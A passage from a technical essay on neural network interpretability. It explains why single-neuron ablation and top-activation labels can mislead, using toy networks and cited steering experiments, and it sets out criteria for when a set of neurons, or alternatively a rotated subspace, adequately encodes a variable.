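
Suppose 16 neurons encode the truth value *a* equally, so that each has the value 0.25 if *a* is true and 0 if it is false. The next layer multiplies each activation by 0.25, adds the results and rounds the sum. If *a* is true, the sum is 16 × 0.0625 = 1. Ablating any one neuron to zero lowers it to 0.94, which still rounds to 1, so testing the neurons one at a time gives 16 null results, even though they are the only neurons that carry the variable. The answer changes only when nine of them are set to zero together,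 which lowers the sum to 0.44.

A null result therefore shows only that the network can do without this neuron while the others work normally. The neuron may still carry information about the variable or have a role in a group. A graded measure, such as the log-odds of the answer, would show the drop from 1 to 0.94 even if the answer stayed the same. But it can miss both neurons if each holds a complete copy of the variable and the next layer needs only one.

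A positive result is also ambiguous, as the two-neuron layer that encodes a and b in rotated directions shows. Setting neuron 1 to zero makes the network fail on one of its four possible states, where a is false and b is true. Setting neuron 2 to zero makes it fail on the state where a is true and b is false. Accuracy falls to 75% in both cases.

| Neuron set to zero | State with the wrong answer | Values the next layer reads there |
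|---|---|---|
| 1 | a false, b true | both false |
| 2 | a true, b false | both false |

Neuron 1's activation depends on both a and b (0.6 × a − 0.8 × b), so an experimenter who concluded from this that neuron 1 encodes b and neuron 2 encodes a would be wrong about neuron 1. When both relations are true and neuron 2 is set to zero, the next layer loses both values but still gives the right answer, because two false values also match. Ablation measures damage to the output, which can stay the same even when several variables change.

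### What the strongest examples leave out

Another common method labels a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. In the same two-neuron layer, this method would label neuron 1 "only the first pair matches" and neuron 2 "both pairs match", because those inputs activate them most.

Both labels correctly describe the peaks, but neither names a variable of the algorithm. They also leave out most of the encoding. Neuron 1 is at −0.8 when only the second pair matches, and neuron 2 takes the values 0.8 and 0.6 for two states that have the same label. The next layer cannot recover a and b without these lower and negative values. When a variable lies along a rotated direction, the relevant inputs are those with the highest and lowest values along that direction, and they may not appear in any single neuron's list.

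Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labeled every MLP neuron in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. For each neuron, they chose among 20 candidate descriptions by how well a second model could use each one to predict the neuron's activations. This is more demanding than looking at a few examples, but it still tests only whether a description predicts when the neuron is active, not what the neuron does.

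In Arora and colleagues' second experiment, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as the group's label suggests. But none of the factors applied to the "state" group changed the model's first choice. Although that group's six labels describe statehood and related ideas well enough, and its neurons scored high in the attribution, this intervention gives no evidence that the neurons play the role the labels imply. The paper also marks 13 of the 23 neurons with a minus sign, apparently because they matter here through negative activations, which a list of each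 neuron's highest activations would have missed.

The best example of a useful single neuron comes from the same experiment. It is a neuron in layer 23 with a label about the word "is" before state capitals. In most of 50 questions about different cities, scaling this neuron alone could change the model's top prediction from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore have a consistent, interpretable effect. However, the experiment does not show that the model represents "name a capital" only in this neuron, and scaling an activation is a weaker test than copying its value from another prompt.

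### When a set of neurons is enough

Whether a set of neurons is an adequate description depends on the claim. To show that the neurons control an output, it is enough to show that changing them changes the output on new inputs and that changing the other neurons does not. The 200 agreement neurons nearly meet this standard.

To say that the neurons encode a particular variable, an experimenter needs stronger evidence:

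1. Copying the set from a source changes the variable as the algorithm predicts, on inputs that played no part in choosing the set.
2. The same swap leaves other variables alone. The masked neurons in *RAVEL* often fail this test.
3. A random set of the same size does much worse, so the choice of neurons matters.
4. A rotation learned at the same site, from the same swaps, does not do much better than the neurons.

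A rotated subspace can outperform an equally sized set of neurons simply because it is more compact, as in Geiger's hand-built network, so the comparison in the fourth condition should let the set of neurons grow. If a larger set matches the subspace without disturbing anything else, the neurons are an adequate description, though a longer one. If the set starts to disturb other variables as it grows, the neurons are shared between variables, and the rotation has an advantage beyond compactness.

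The diagonal of the projection matrix gives each neuron's share of the learned subspace. If the subspace has k dimensions and the k largest shares are all close to 1, copying those k neurons should do almost the same as copying the subspace. The experimenter still has to test this by running the swap, because how close the shares must be to 1 depends on how much error the later layers tolerate. In the rotated AND network, H1 had a share of 0.88, and copying it alone was not quite enough.
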